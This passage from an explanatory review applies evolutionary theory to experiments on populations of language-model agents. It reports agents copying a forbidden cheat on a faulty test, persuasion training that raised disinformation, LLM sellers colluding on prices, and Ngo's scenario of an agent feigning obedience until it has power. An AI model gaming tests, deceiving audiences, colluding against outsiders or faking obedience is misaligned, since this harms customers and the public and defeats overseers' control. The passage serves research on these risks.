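Vallinder and Hughes used a game in which 12 agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them give as much as they like to a partner, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so nobody can return a gift directly. But donors see what their recipient gave in the previous round, what that agent's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents then survive, and six new ones write strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

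Selection here acts on individuals, so giving lowers an agent's chance of being selected unless the reputation it earns brings later gifts. In the standard theory, a strategy of giving only to agents with a good reputation can resist free-riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the giver gives up. This is Hamilton's rule with q in place of relatedness. If the recipient gets twice what the giver gives up, q must be above one half. Once everyone gives, agents that give to anybody earn as much as those that refuse free-riders. If these indiscriminate givers become common, free-riders can return.

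If every agent always gave away everything, the average would reach 30,720 units. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose over the generations, and only three of its five runs succeeded. In those three, agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their units in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Gemini 1.5 Flash's populations sometimes improved and then collapsed. GPT-4o's declined slightly in all five runs.

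These trends do not show how much selection contributed. Suppose the discarded agents give an average of 46 per cent, the survivors 50 per cent and the new agents 56 per cent. If the survivors go on giving 50 per cent, the population average rises from 48 to 53 per cent. The change splits into

½(survivors − discarded) + ½(new − survivors) = 2 + 3 percentage points.

Selection accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 come from whatever made the new agents more generous than the survivors whose advice they read.

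Vallinder and Hughes saw signs that both selection and the way new agents wrote their strategies affected generosity. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The agents knew that the best half would survive, and each reasoned about what would succeed before writing its strategy. Passing on the advice of randomly chosen agents would show how much improvement occurs without selection. Vallinder and Hughes suggest another test, comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed set of opponents. An agent's giving depends partly on its partners, so an unchanged strategy can look more generous in a more generous population.

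The evidence that reputation mattered is better. When donors could see only one round back, cooperation among Claude agents grew less, and Gemini's gains disappeared. Another version let donors pay to punish a recipient by reducing its wealth. Claude's populations became richer, although its agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

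### A market with a neutral control

Pilgrim and colleagues prevented the agents from reasoning about success. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) for 25 rounds. The agents had no information about how the market paid them, received no results and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for each token, a short piece of text. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent. In a neutral condition without payments, they replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other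 random agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original prompts with descendants at the end | Agents descended from the most successful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

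To break even, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time in the first market and use at most 100 tokens in the second. An agent with the starting averages lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. By the last round, the average agent gained 70 units a round in the first market but still lost 60 in the second.

Selection may explain only part of the first result, because accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, about half the rise in the market with fines. The neutral rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that the model tends to write prompts with instructions to work more carefully. This bias may have had less effect in the market, where prompts were rewritten less often because an average of only 0.74 agents per round were replaced. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than without selection,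 though the increase in tokens was not significantly larger. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy and token use both fell while the neutral trend was upwards, so selection is the clear explanation for the fall.

### Correlated traits

The token market did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy fell along with token use because models that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Biologists call traits linked in this way correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

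Frank's formula for learning systems, Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ, contains this effect. If selection acts on token use (t) but not directly on accuracy (a), the part of the change in average accuracy due to selection is

Cov(a, t) × force on t.

Accuracy falls because the covariance is positive and the force is negative. Regressing fitness on both traits would separate their effects, much as contextual analysis separates the effect of an agent's own trait from that of its team's.

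Unlike hitchhiking in PBT, this effect would probably recur in every new run, because the link between token use and accuracy came from the model. The two were also strongly correlated in the neutral condition (0.78).

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew of this link. In a real training run, the designer may not know which traits are correlated with the one the score rewards. The experiment shows that selection on prompts can change a trait the score does not reward, without any agent planning the change. It provides little evidence about cooperation, because the agents competed for places but could not improve or worsen each other's answers.

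### Imitation in large and small groups

To study social dilemmas, Willis and colleagues had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies in plain language and turn them into programs. Half of the instructions asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one. Each model produced 512 strategies of each kind per game.

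The researchers then simulated 512 users. In each generation, a user played four games of 20 rounds in random groups and compared its payoff with that of one other random user. It copied the other's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one that earned 0.2 more about 55 per cent of the time. Selection in each generation is therefore gentle, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

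The users played three games. In the public goods game, the multiplication factor was 2. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows more slowly if they take too much. In all three, a strategy could depend on how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not on which ones. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent for the best.

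| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in large groups. In small groups, many Collective users remained in the public goods and common-pool games, but not in the collective-risk game.

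Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains this. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four contains only Collective users, and such a group may do very well. A group of 64 is almost never all Collective. The number of games per generation matters because, as in capture the flag, luck with partners averages out over many games. In groups of four, the standard deviation of a user's share of Collective partners is about 14 percentage points over four games and 7 points over 16. Fewer games therefore leave more chance variation between users' scores, which selection between groups could act on.

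Their own check casts doubt on this explanation. With 16 games instead of four, Collective users in small groups made up 40, 19 and 54 per cent of the population, almost the same as before. The theory suggests this is because good partners raise the scores of both Selfish and Collective users, so luck with partners makes scores noisier without favouring either attitude. Unlike groups in the Traulsen-Nowak model, these groups don't last or divide. When groups are filled at random, cooperation spreads only if it benefits the cooperator.

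Over 20 rounds, contributing may raise a player's own payoff in a small group because many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others do. Each player makes up a third of the other players that a member of a group of four sees, but only 1/63 in a group of 64. A player also loses less by contributing in the small group. When contributions are multiplied by 2, it gets back half of each coin it contributes in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Reciprocity and this smaller loss probably explain more of the difference between small and large groups than group selection does.

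The attitudes are also poor predictors of behaviour. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, and nearly half of those were Selfish. But welfare remained high because Gemini's Selfish strategies manage the resource well in small groups.

A user that switches draws a random strategy from the chosen set rather than copying the particular program that did well. The experiment can therefore show which existing models and attitudes spread when users copy success, but not what strategies a model would develop if its weights were trained on the payoffs.

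### Tournaments in which cooperation lasts

Other studies have found lasting cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used four newer models to repeat a design from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a two-player, 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote strategies in response to three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until only one of the three attitudes was left.

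When the three types of agent started in equal numbers, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, aggressive agents won in 12 to 65 per cent of runs, always less than their initial share of 67 per cent. Cooperation weakened when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. With that noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents won in 52 to 77 per cent of runs.

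The average payoffs per round for GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, with the simplest prompt and no noise, show why cooperation did well.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Cooperative | 1.07 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

The cooperative strategies earned more against every kind of opponent. They almost always cooperated with each other, but did so in less than 3 per cent of rounds with aggressive strategies. An aggressive agent gained almost nothing from its first few defections over 1,000 rounds. Although a single round of this game is a social dilemma, the choice between these strategies for the full game is not. By West and colleagues' definitions, their cooperation is mutual benefit, and individual-level selection should favour it.

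Willis and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 Mini, and users with its Selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64. The two results therefore do not show that newer models have become more or less cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the size of the population or the method of selection explains the conflict. The difference between the games seems a more likely explanation, because an agent in the public goods game can only withdraw help from the whole group, while an agent in the other game can withdraw it from a particular defector for hundreds of rounds.

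Repeated meetings may also explain why two studies of GPT-4o agents had different results. The agents became less generous in Vallinder and Hughes's game, in which partners never meet again. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 agents on networks to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and their prompts evolved for 100 generations in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, although its stability depended on the network.

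Starting strategies can determine much of the result. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) reported that punishment sustained cooperation among eight agents who shared restaurant bills. The agents could imitate better earners, but only by choosing among four strategies the researchers had written. Three always cooperated, and the fourth defected only until another agent punished it. No strategy kept defecting after punishment, so punishment was likely to work.

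### When rivals sit at the same table

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that selection can favour different models depending on who competes with whom. In the study's game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player. If the pool falls short, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

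Most of the five models tested contributed about an equal share whatever the risk. Four contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing only cost them money. When the researchers added an instruction that only the agent's own payoff mattered, three of those four contributed much less at zero risk. So cooperation in these models was partly a default response to the instructions rather than a calculation from the payoffs.

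Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. When p is 0.9 and the other five players each pay exactly 20 in total, everyone keeps 20 if the sixth also pays 20. If the sixth skips the last payment, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target, so players keep their remaining units with probability 0.1. The sixth player's expected payoff is then 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, while each of the others expects 0.1 × 20 = 2. Skipping the payment lowers its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, but leaves it with a higher expected payoff than the other players.

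The researchers used payoffs from real games to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated better earners. When the whole population played at one table, Qwen did best, because a player who contributes less than its tablemates earns more than they do. At p = 0.9, populations selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when a model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with random tables, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its share, when p was 0.5 or 0.9. A population of only seven or eight agents was enough for this switch from Qwen to Gemini. At low risk, Qwen did best in both the single-table population and the population of 30.

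An evolutionary biologist would expect this result, because reducing everyone's payoff can help an agent only if it competes mainly with those it harms. But the calculation covers only these five fixed models, and the winner could change when the researchers removed one or weakened selection.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou trained the weights of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated twenty people, who chose the message they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning message. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

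| Model and task | Gain in win rate, in percentage points | Problem measured | Share of messages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
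| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Deceptive content increased in every case except the last. Most changes were small in absolute terms, though Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled. The gains extended beyond simulated audiences to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales messages in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

This may be another case of correlated traits, if exaggerated messages are often more persuasive. But Qwen's sales messages became more misleading even though they won hardly more often, so part of the increase may come from the training itself. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would measure that part, as Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition did for prompts, but El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones.

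Their experiment is the closest of these to an ordinary training run, because the change remains in the weights. Selection is still between two messages from one model rather than between agents. Training moves the model towards the winning message, much as an evolution strategy moves the parent towards its better variants. The score measures only the audience's approval and leaves out the losses of people harmed by a false message.

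### Cheating that spreads by example

Behaviour can also spread through a population when no agent is copied more than another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. Cheating meant writing code to pass it anyway, which the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments used released models with fixed weights.

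In the first experiments, with GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours but not whether it had passed. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

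The experiments did not copy or overwrite any agents, so the whole increase belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Someone who saw only the rising curve might still conclude that selection favoured cheating.

Success affected what agents copied. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the example's acceptance. But in another experiment, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. The test was faulty and failed every correct solution, so the cheat may have spread partly because it showed agents how to pass.

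The habit did not reliably pass to new agents. When agents continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. A training process could make the habit last by copying agents that pass the test or by training later models on accepted work. Vaid's experiments did neither, and it is still unknown whether an accepted cheat in training data would cause lasting harm.

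## When cooperation becomes collusion

Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms outsiders or defeats the purpose of those who set up the system. For example, sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. The same act can be cooperation within a small group and defection within a larger one.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) describes a simulated market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, all four charge 1.33. A single company that owned all four would charge 2.05.

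| | Profit of each seller per period |
|---|---|
| All charge 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All charge 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One charges 1.50, three charge 2.05 | 0.34 for the one, 0.08 for the others |

For the sellers this is a social dilemma in which the one that undercuts is the defector, but its defection helps the buyers. Under the formula Lee uses for the buyers' benefit, a price rise from 1.33 to 2.05 reduces that benefit by a total of 0.66 per period, while the four sellers together gain only 0.48.

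Players in a tournament can collude by deliberately losing games to a partner. This is altruistic towards the partner, but it pushes other entrants down the ranking and makes the ranking a worse guide to skill.

Ordinary teamwork can harm outsiders too, since a good pass in football is bad for the other team. But the designers of a football game want each team to try to beat the other, so passing serves their purpose. If they instead rewarded each team for its goals and did not penalise it for conceding, the two teams could take turns letting each other score. Both would earn more reward, but the training would be useless to the designers. Secrecy is often a sign of collusion but isn't part of the definition, since sellers can collude through prices everyone can see.

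### When selection favours harming outsiders

Copying whole teams favours agents that help their teammates. Its effect on outsiders depends on whether they compete with the team for the same places in the next round.

If a trainer copied groups of sellers according to their total profit, it would make more copies of groups that kept prices high. The buyers' losses would not affect this selection, because buyers do not compete with sellers for places in the population.

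Rival teams do compete for places, so harming them can pay even if it brings no direct gain. Suppose m teams each score W and leave copies in proportion to their scores, with a fixed number of places in total. One team then gives up c points to take d points away from a rival. Its share of the places changes from 1/m to

(W − c)/(mW − c − d),

which is an increase if d > (m − 1)c. With W = 10, c = 1 and d = 5, a team with a single rival raises its share from 50 to 64 per cent. With ten teams, the same act lowers its share from 10 to 9.6 per cent, because the other eight teams benefit from the rival's loss without paying for it. This is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of −1/(m − 1) between the team and its victim. A trainer can make such harm less profitable by having many teams compete for the same places, or remove the incentive by scoring each team on a task where the others cannot affect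 it.

Helpers also need to direct their help to other helpers. This happens automatically in teams of clones, but unrelated agents need a signal to recognise each other.

### Greenbeards and secret handshakes

In the 1960s Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them help anyone else who has it. Richard Dawkins later illustrated the idea with a green beard, and biologists now call such genes greenbeards. Gardner's *The greenbeard effect* explains that two carriers may be no more alike than strangers in the rest of their genes. They are still related at the gene for helping, which is enough for selection to favour it.

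The weakness is that a "falsebeard" can have the marker without helping. Suppose agents from a large population meet in random pairs. A fraction g of the population has the beard and helps other bearded agents, a fraction f has the beard but never helps, and the rest have no beard. Their average payoffs are

- greenbeard: gb − (g + f)c;
- falsebeard: gb;
- no beard: 0.

If q is the share of bearded agents that help, greenbeards do better than beardless agents when qb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of bearded agents must help. But falsebeards, which have the beard but don't help, always do better than greenbeards, so q falls until the beard is useless as a sign of who will help.

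Biologists have found both greenbeard genes and cells that cheat. In a social amoeba, some cells become spores while others form a stalk and leave no descendants. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) reports that in mixtures of normal cells and mutants without the gene, the mutants produced more spores and the normal cells produced more stalk. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* reports a similar disadvantage for cells that make a sticky protein when they grow beside cells that do not.

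A greenbeard can also spread by harming those without it. Gardner's examples include bacteria that poison other bacteria, and fire ants whose workers kill queens that lack the workers' version of a gene.

Gardner expects greenbeards to be more common in organisms that reproduce asexually, because asexual reproduction is less likely to separate the marker from the helping behaviour. PBT copies whole networks, which also keeps the two together. But if agents learn from their own payoffs between rounds of copying, an agent can learn to keep the marker and stop helping.

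The economist Arthur Robson used a similar idea in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) to explain how a population could escape from a poor outcome. In the game of hares and stags, for example, a population of hare hunters can persist indefinitely because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Robson adds a mutant with a "secret handshake", a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff. The mutant hunts stags with partners that give the signal and hares with everyone else, so it never does worse than the others and does better whenever it meets another mutant. Faking the signal gains nothing here, because an agent whose partner is hunting stags does best to hunt stags too.

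In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by copying the handshake that cooperators use to recognize each other and then defecting. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) models how this affects a population over time. Mutants with a handshake invade a population of defectors, and a second kind of mutant then copies the handshake and defects against everyone. Cooperation collapses until a new handshake appears. When mutations are extremely rare, the population cooperates half of the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods.

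### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, the organisers of a new competition added noise that randomly changed some moves, and they invited researchers to enter more than one program.

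Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe the entries from the University of Southampton, four teams of 28 programs each. They made up 112 of the 223 entries, according to Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, who entered rival teams. (A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) gives only 60.)

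The programs could not communicate except through their moves. Each therefore began every game with a fixed sequence of moves that its teammates would recognise, using an error-correcting code to cope with noise. What it did next depended on its opponent:

- An ordinary member that met its team's leader cooperated while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member 0.
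- Two ordinary members cooperated, for 3 points each.
- An ordinary member that met an outsider defected for the rest of the game, so the outsider could earn at most 1 point a round.
- A leader that met an outsider played tit-for-tat.

Southampton programs took the first three places in the league without noise. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16 per cent more than the best entry from outside Southampton. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution let agents "collude, rather than compete with each other". The rules allowed teams, so nobody cheated, but the result gave little evidence of which strategy was best for a single player.

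Throwing a game lowers the team's total, since the leader and the member earn 5 points a round between them instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. A competition between team totals would not have rewarded it. The tactic worked because the prize went to the highest individual score, and the researchers did not mind which of their programs won. Scoring individuals therefore does not prevent group behaviour when the individuals serve a common purpose. It can even encourage a more extreme form, in which most members give up their own chance of winning to help a few win. In 2018, *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* used such an incentive deliberately, giving the winner of a tournament every agent's points to entice learning agents to collude.

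Whether collusion lasts in a training run depends on whether the programs that throw games to help another win are copied. If the trainer fills the next round with copies of the winner, those helpers disappear, and the new leaders have no programs to exploit. The arrangement could last if one program contained both roles, because copying the winner would also copy the helper's behavior, much as a queen ant carries the genes that make her daughters sterile workers.

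Rogers and colleagues tested their teams under repeated selection. The simulations included 18 other strategies, and each move had a one in ten chance of going wrong. After each tournament, they compared random pairs of players and copied the one with the higher score. A team of one leader and four members won 94 per cent of these contests, close to the 96 per cent it won without selection.

The team survived because its ordinary members were not sacrificing much. They averaged 2.29 points a round, compared with 2.57 for the leader and 2.22 for the best outsider. Noise makes it hard for strategies like tit-for-tat to keep cooperating, but teammates that recognise each other can ignore accidental defections. By West and colleagues' definitions, joining such a team is mutual benefit. In tournaments without noise, members that lose on purpose usually rank poorly, and selection against low scorers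 can remove them.

The Southampton programs also guarded against falsebeards. Members checked that a supposed teammate cooperated, and leaders used a different code from members. An opponent could not easily learn and use the leader's code, because each pair of programs met only once. Agents that meet thousands of times in training would have more chances to learn such a code.

Slany and Kienreich's entries show how much team size matters. They submitted a team of more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one. They estimate that 100 more helpers would have raised their best team leader's score from 96,291 points to 196,291, well ahead of Southampton. This is an extreme form of a problem in PBT, where an agent's rating can rise because the population contains many agents it beats.

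Detecting such teams is difficult. In 2005 Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs of throwing games to the winner of a league for individual entries. They then found that the same programs also gave in to the researchers' own entry, without any arrangement. This was probably because both high scorers tried to repair accidental breakdowns in cooperation with moves that happened to make the weaker programs cooperate. Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can always determine whether a set of programs is colluding.

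### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The Southampton researchers designed their programs to collude, but pricing algorithms can reach a similar result without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), sellers that used Q-learning consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

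In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed language models in the same kind of market. Each of two sellers received instructions to maximise its long-term profit, with no suggestion to cooperate or avoid price wars. Both saw all past prices, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, profits came close to those of a monopoly. Another version, which mentioned selling more by lowering the price, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level.

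Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. They returned a run to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage that advised against price wars. Prices then rose substantially, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. Their main results also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

Lee compared four inexpensive models in the market with four sellers. Each type of market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods, with profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent the monopoly level.

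| Sellers | Price | Profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Profits averaged 40 per cent when sellers ran the same model and 31 per cent in mixed markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Although clones cooperate more in the robot experiments, kin selection theory does not predict more collusion among sellers that run the same model, because no process copied the successful sellers and no seller received credit for its copies' profits.

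None of these experiments involved selection among agents. The Q-learners updated their own estimates, and the language models kept fixed weights and changed only their notes and prices. In the Price equation, the whole rise in prices therefore belongs to the transmission term, as does the cheating that spread by example in Vaid's experiments.

Selection could begin if businesses copied the software of more profitable rivals. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices highest but earned less than Claude, which earned less than DeepSeek, because the others charged slightly less than Gemini and took more customers. This suggests that businesses copying the best earner in their own market would switch to DeepSeek, although a market with only DeepSeek sellers is much less profitable than one with only Gemini sellers. Selection within markets would therefore lower prices, whereas selection between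 markets would raise them by favoring the more profitable all-Gemini markets.

Language models can also make explicit agreements. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes sellers with an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise profit. They used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices.

### Collusion or unfinished learning?

Some economists argue that learning algorithms set high prices partly because their learning is incomplete. According to Lee's summary of the dispute, Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that sellers can appear to collude because they have explored too little. A seller that has seldom tried a lower price may not have discovered that it would be more profitable.

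Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, give this objection some support. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper of two sellers wins all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 combinations had reached competitive prices. But combinations in which both algorithms learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to do so, so a shorter experiment could have mistaken slow learning for collusion. More time does not always lead to competitive prices, though, as one algorithm, UCB, still charged nearly the maximum price when it played against itself.

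The punishment that Calvano and colleagues found is better evidence of collusion than a high price alone, because it gives sellers a reason not to undercut. Lee's language models punished undercutting much less. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. Their prices seem to have stayed high largely because rivals did little to exploit this weak punishment.

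Some high prices are not collusion, because they harm customers without helping the sellers. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. GPT sellers also set prices so high that they lost customers and profit.

Whether language models collude also depends on how a business uses them. Bichler and colleagues found that models could keep prices high when they chose a price every period and saw all recent prices. Other models received summaries of their own profits and chose only a range of prices with probabilities every 25 periods. These moved towards competitive prices when they played against models of the same kind. Instructions alone may not be enough to stop collusion. Lee cites a study of two-seller markets in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt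 did not.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

Self-play can accidentally create something like a secret handshake. In the landmark game from *PopGen*, each run of self-play may settle on any of the four meeting places. Two agents from the same run always meet, but if each run settles on a place at random, agents from different runs meet only a quarter of the time. Testing an agent against a copy of itself can't reveal the problem, because the copy follows the same convention.

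Such conventions are more elaborate in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Agents trained by self-play may learn to use a hint about a colour to tell a partner to play a particular card. They can score almost perfectly with their usual partners but very badly with agents from another training run. Trainers can find such conventions by pairing agents from separate runs.

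A private convention becomes a means of collusion when agents use it to decide whom to help and whom to harm, as the Southampton programs did. It is not collusion if it only makes an agent a poor partner for strangers. Agents have a reason to treat others differently in this way when a population contains several lines of descent, but not in self-play, where they never meet strangers.

Agents with different habits can still coordinate if they have time to adjust. In Lee's markets, Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, yet markets with two of each settled in every run and were the most profitable.

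### Competition between teams of language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether rivalry between groups makes language models more cooperative. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three sets of rules. In the first, each agent played all the others and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only against the other team. In the third, agents played everyone and tried to maximise both their own score and their team's.

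| Share of moves that were cooperative | Own score, all opponents | Team score, other team only | Both scores, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi-4 cooperated most under the third set of rules, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. They also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when their opponent's team was unknown. Cogito cooperated most under the second set of rules, but it did worst on questions about the game.

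The experiment does not show that selection between groups makes agents help teammates and harm rivals, because the models' weights were fixed and no team was copied. The instructions also explain much of the result. Two teammates who cooperate add 6 points to their team's score, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so an agent aiming for a high team score should cooperate with teammates. Under the second set of rules, agents had no teammates to play with, which makes the overall rates hard to compare.

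To test the effect of selection, researchers could give every agent the same neutral instructions, copy whole teams according to their scores, and measure how agents treat teammates and rivals over many generations. They should also vary the number of teams, because harming a rival helps a team most when there are only two.

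## Whether selection gives agents or groups goals of their own

Some AI safety researchers expect agents that train together to acquire goals nobody chose for them. Richard Ngo argues this in *Multi-agent safety* (2020), a forum post about how developers might one day build AI with general intelligence. The argument has three premises:

1. Interaction with other agents creates pressures that are not in the reward function.
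2. Under these pressures, agents come to pursue whatever reliably goes along with success.
3. Agents keep these pursuits when they move to new settings.

Ngo imagines agents rewarded for gathering food in a virtual world. To gather more than their rivals, they might work out the world's physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. General skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, so researchers would reward food gathering only because it makes agents compete and cooperate. Acquiring resources and building coalitions would help in almost any situation, so Ngo expects them to become core motivations.

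If developers then gave one of these agents a little extra training to run a company, it could lose its drive to amass resources, or it could keep the drive and realise that the best way to satisfy it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a drive that long training reinforced many times.

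Hendrycks makes a related argument about competition between companies and between armies, which he expects to favour AI agents that deceive others, gain power and promote their own spread at others' expense. Ngo is more tentative. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), he lists the danger of multi-agent training among claims worth investigating, but adds that he does not believe all of them as stated.

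### From success to motives

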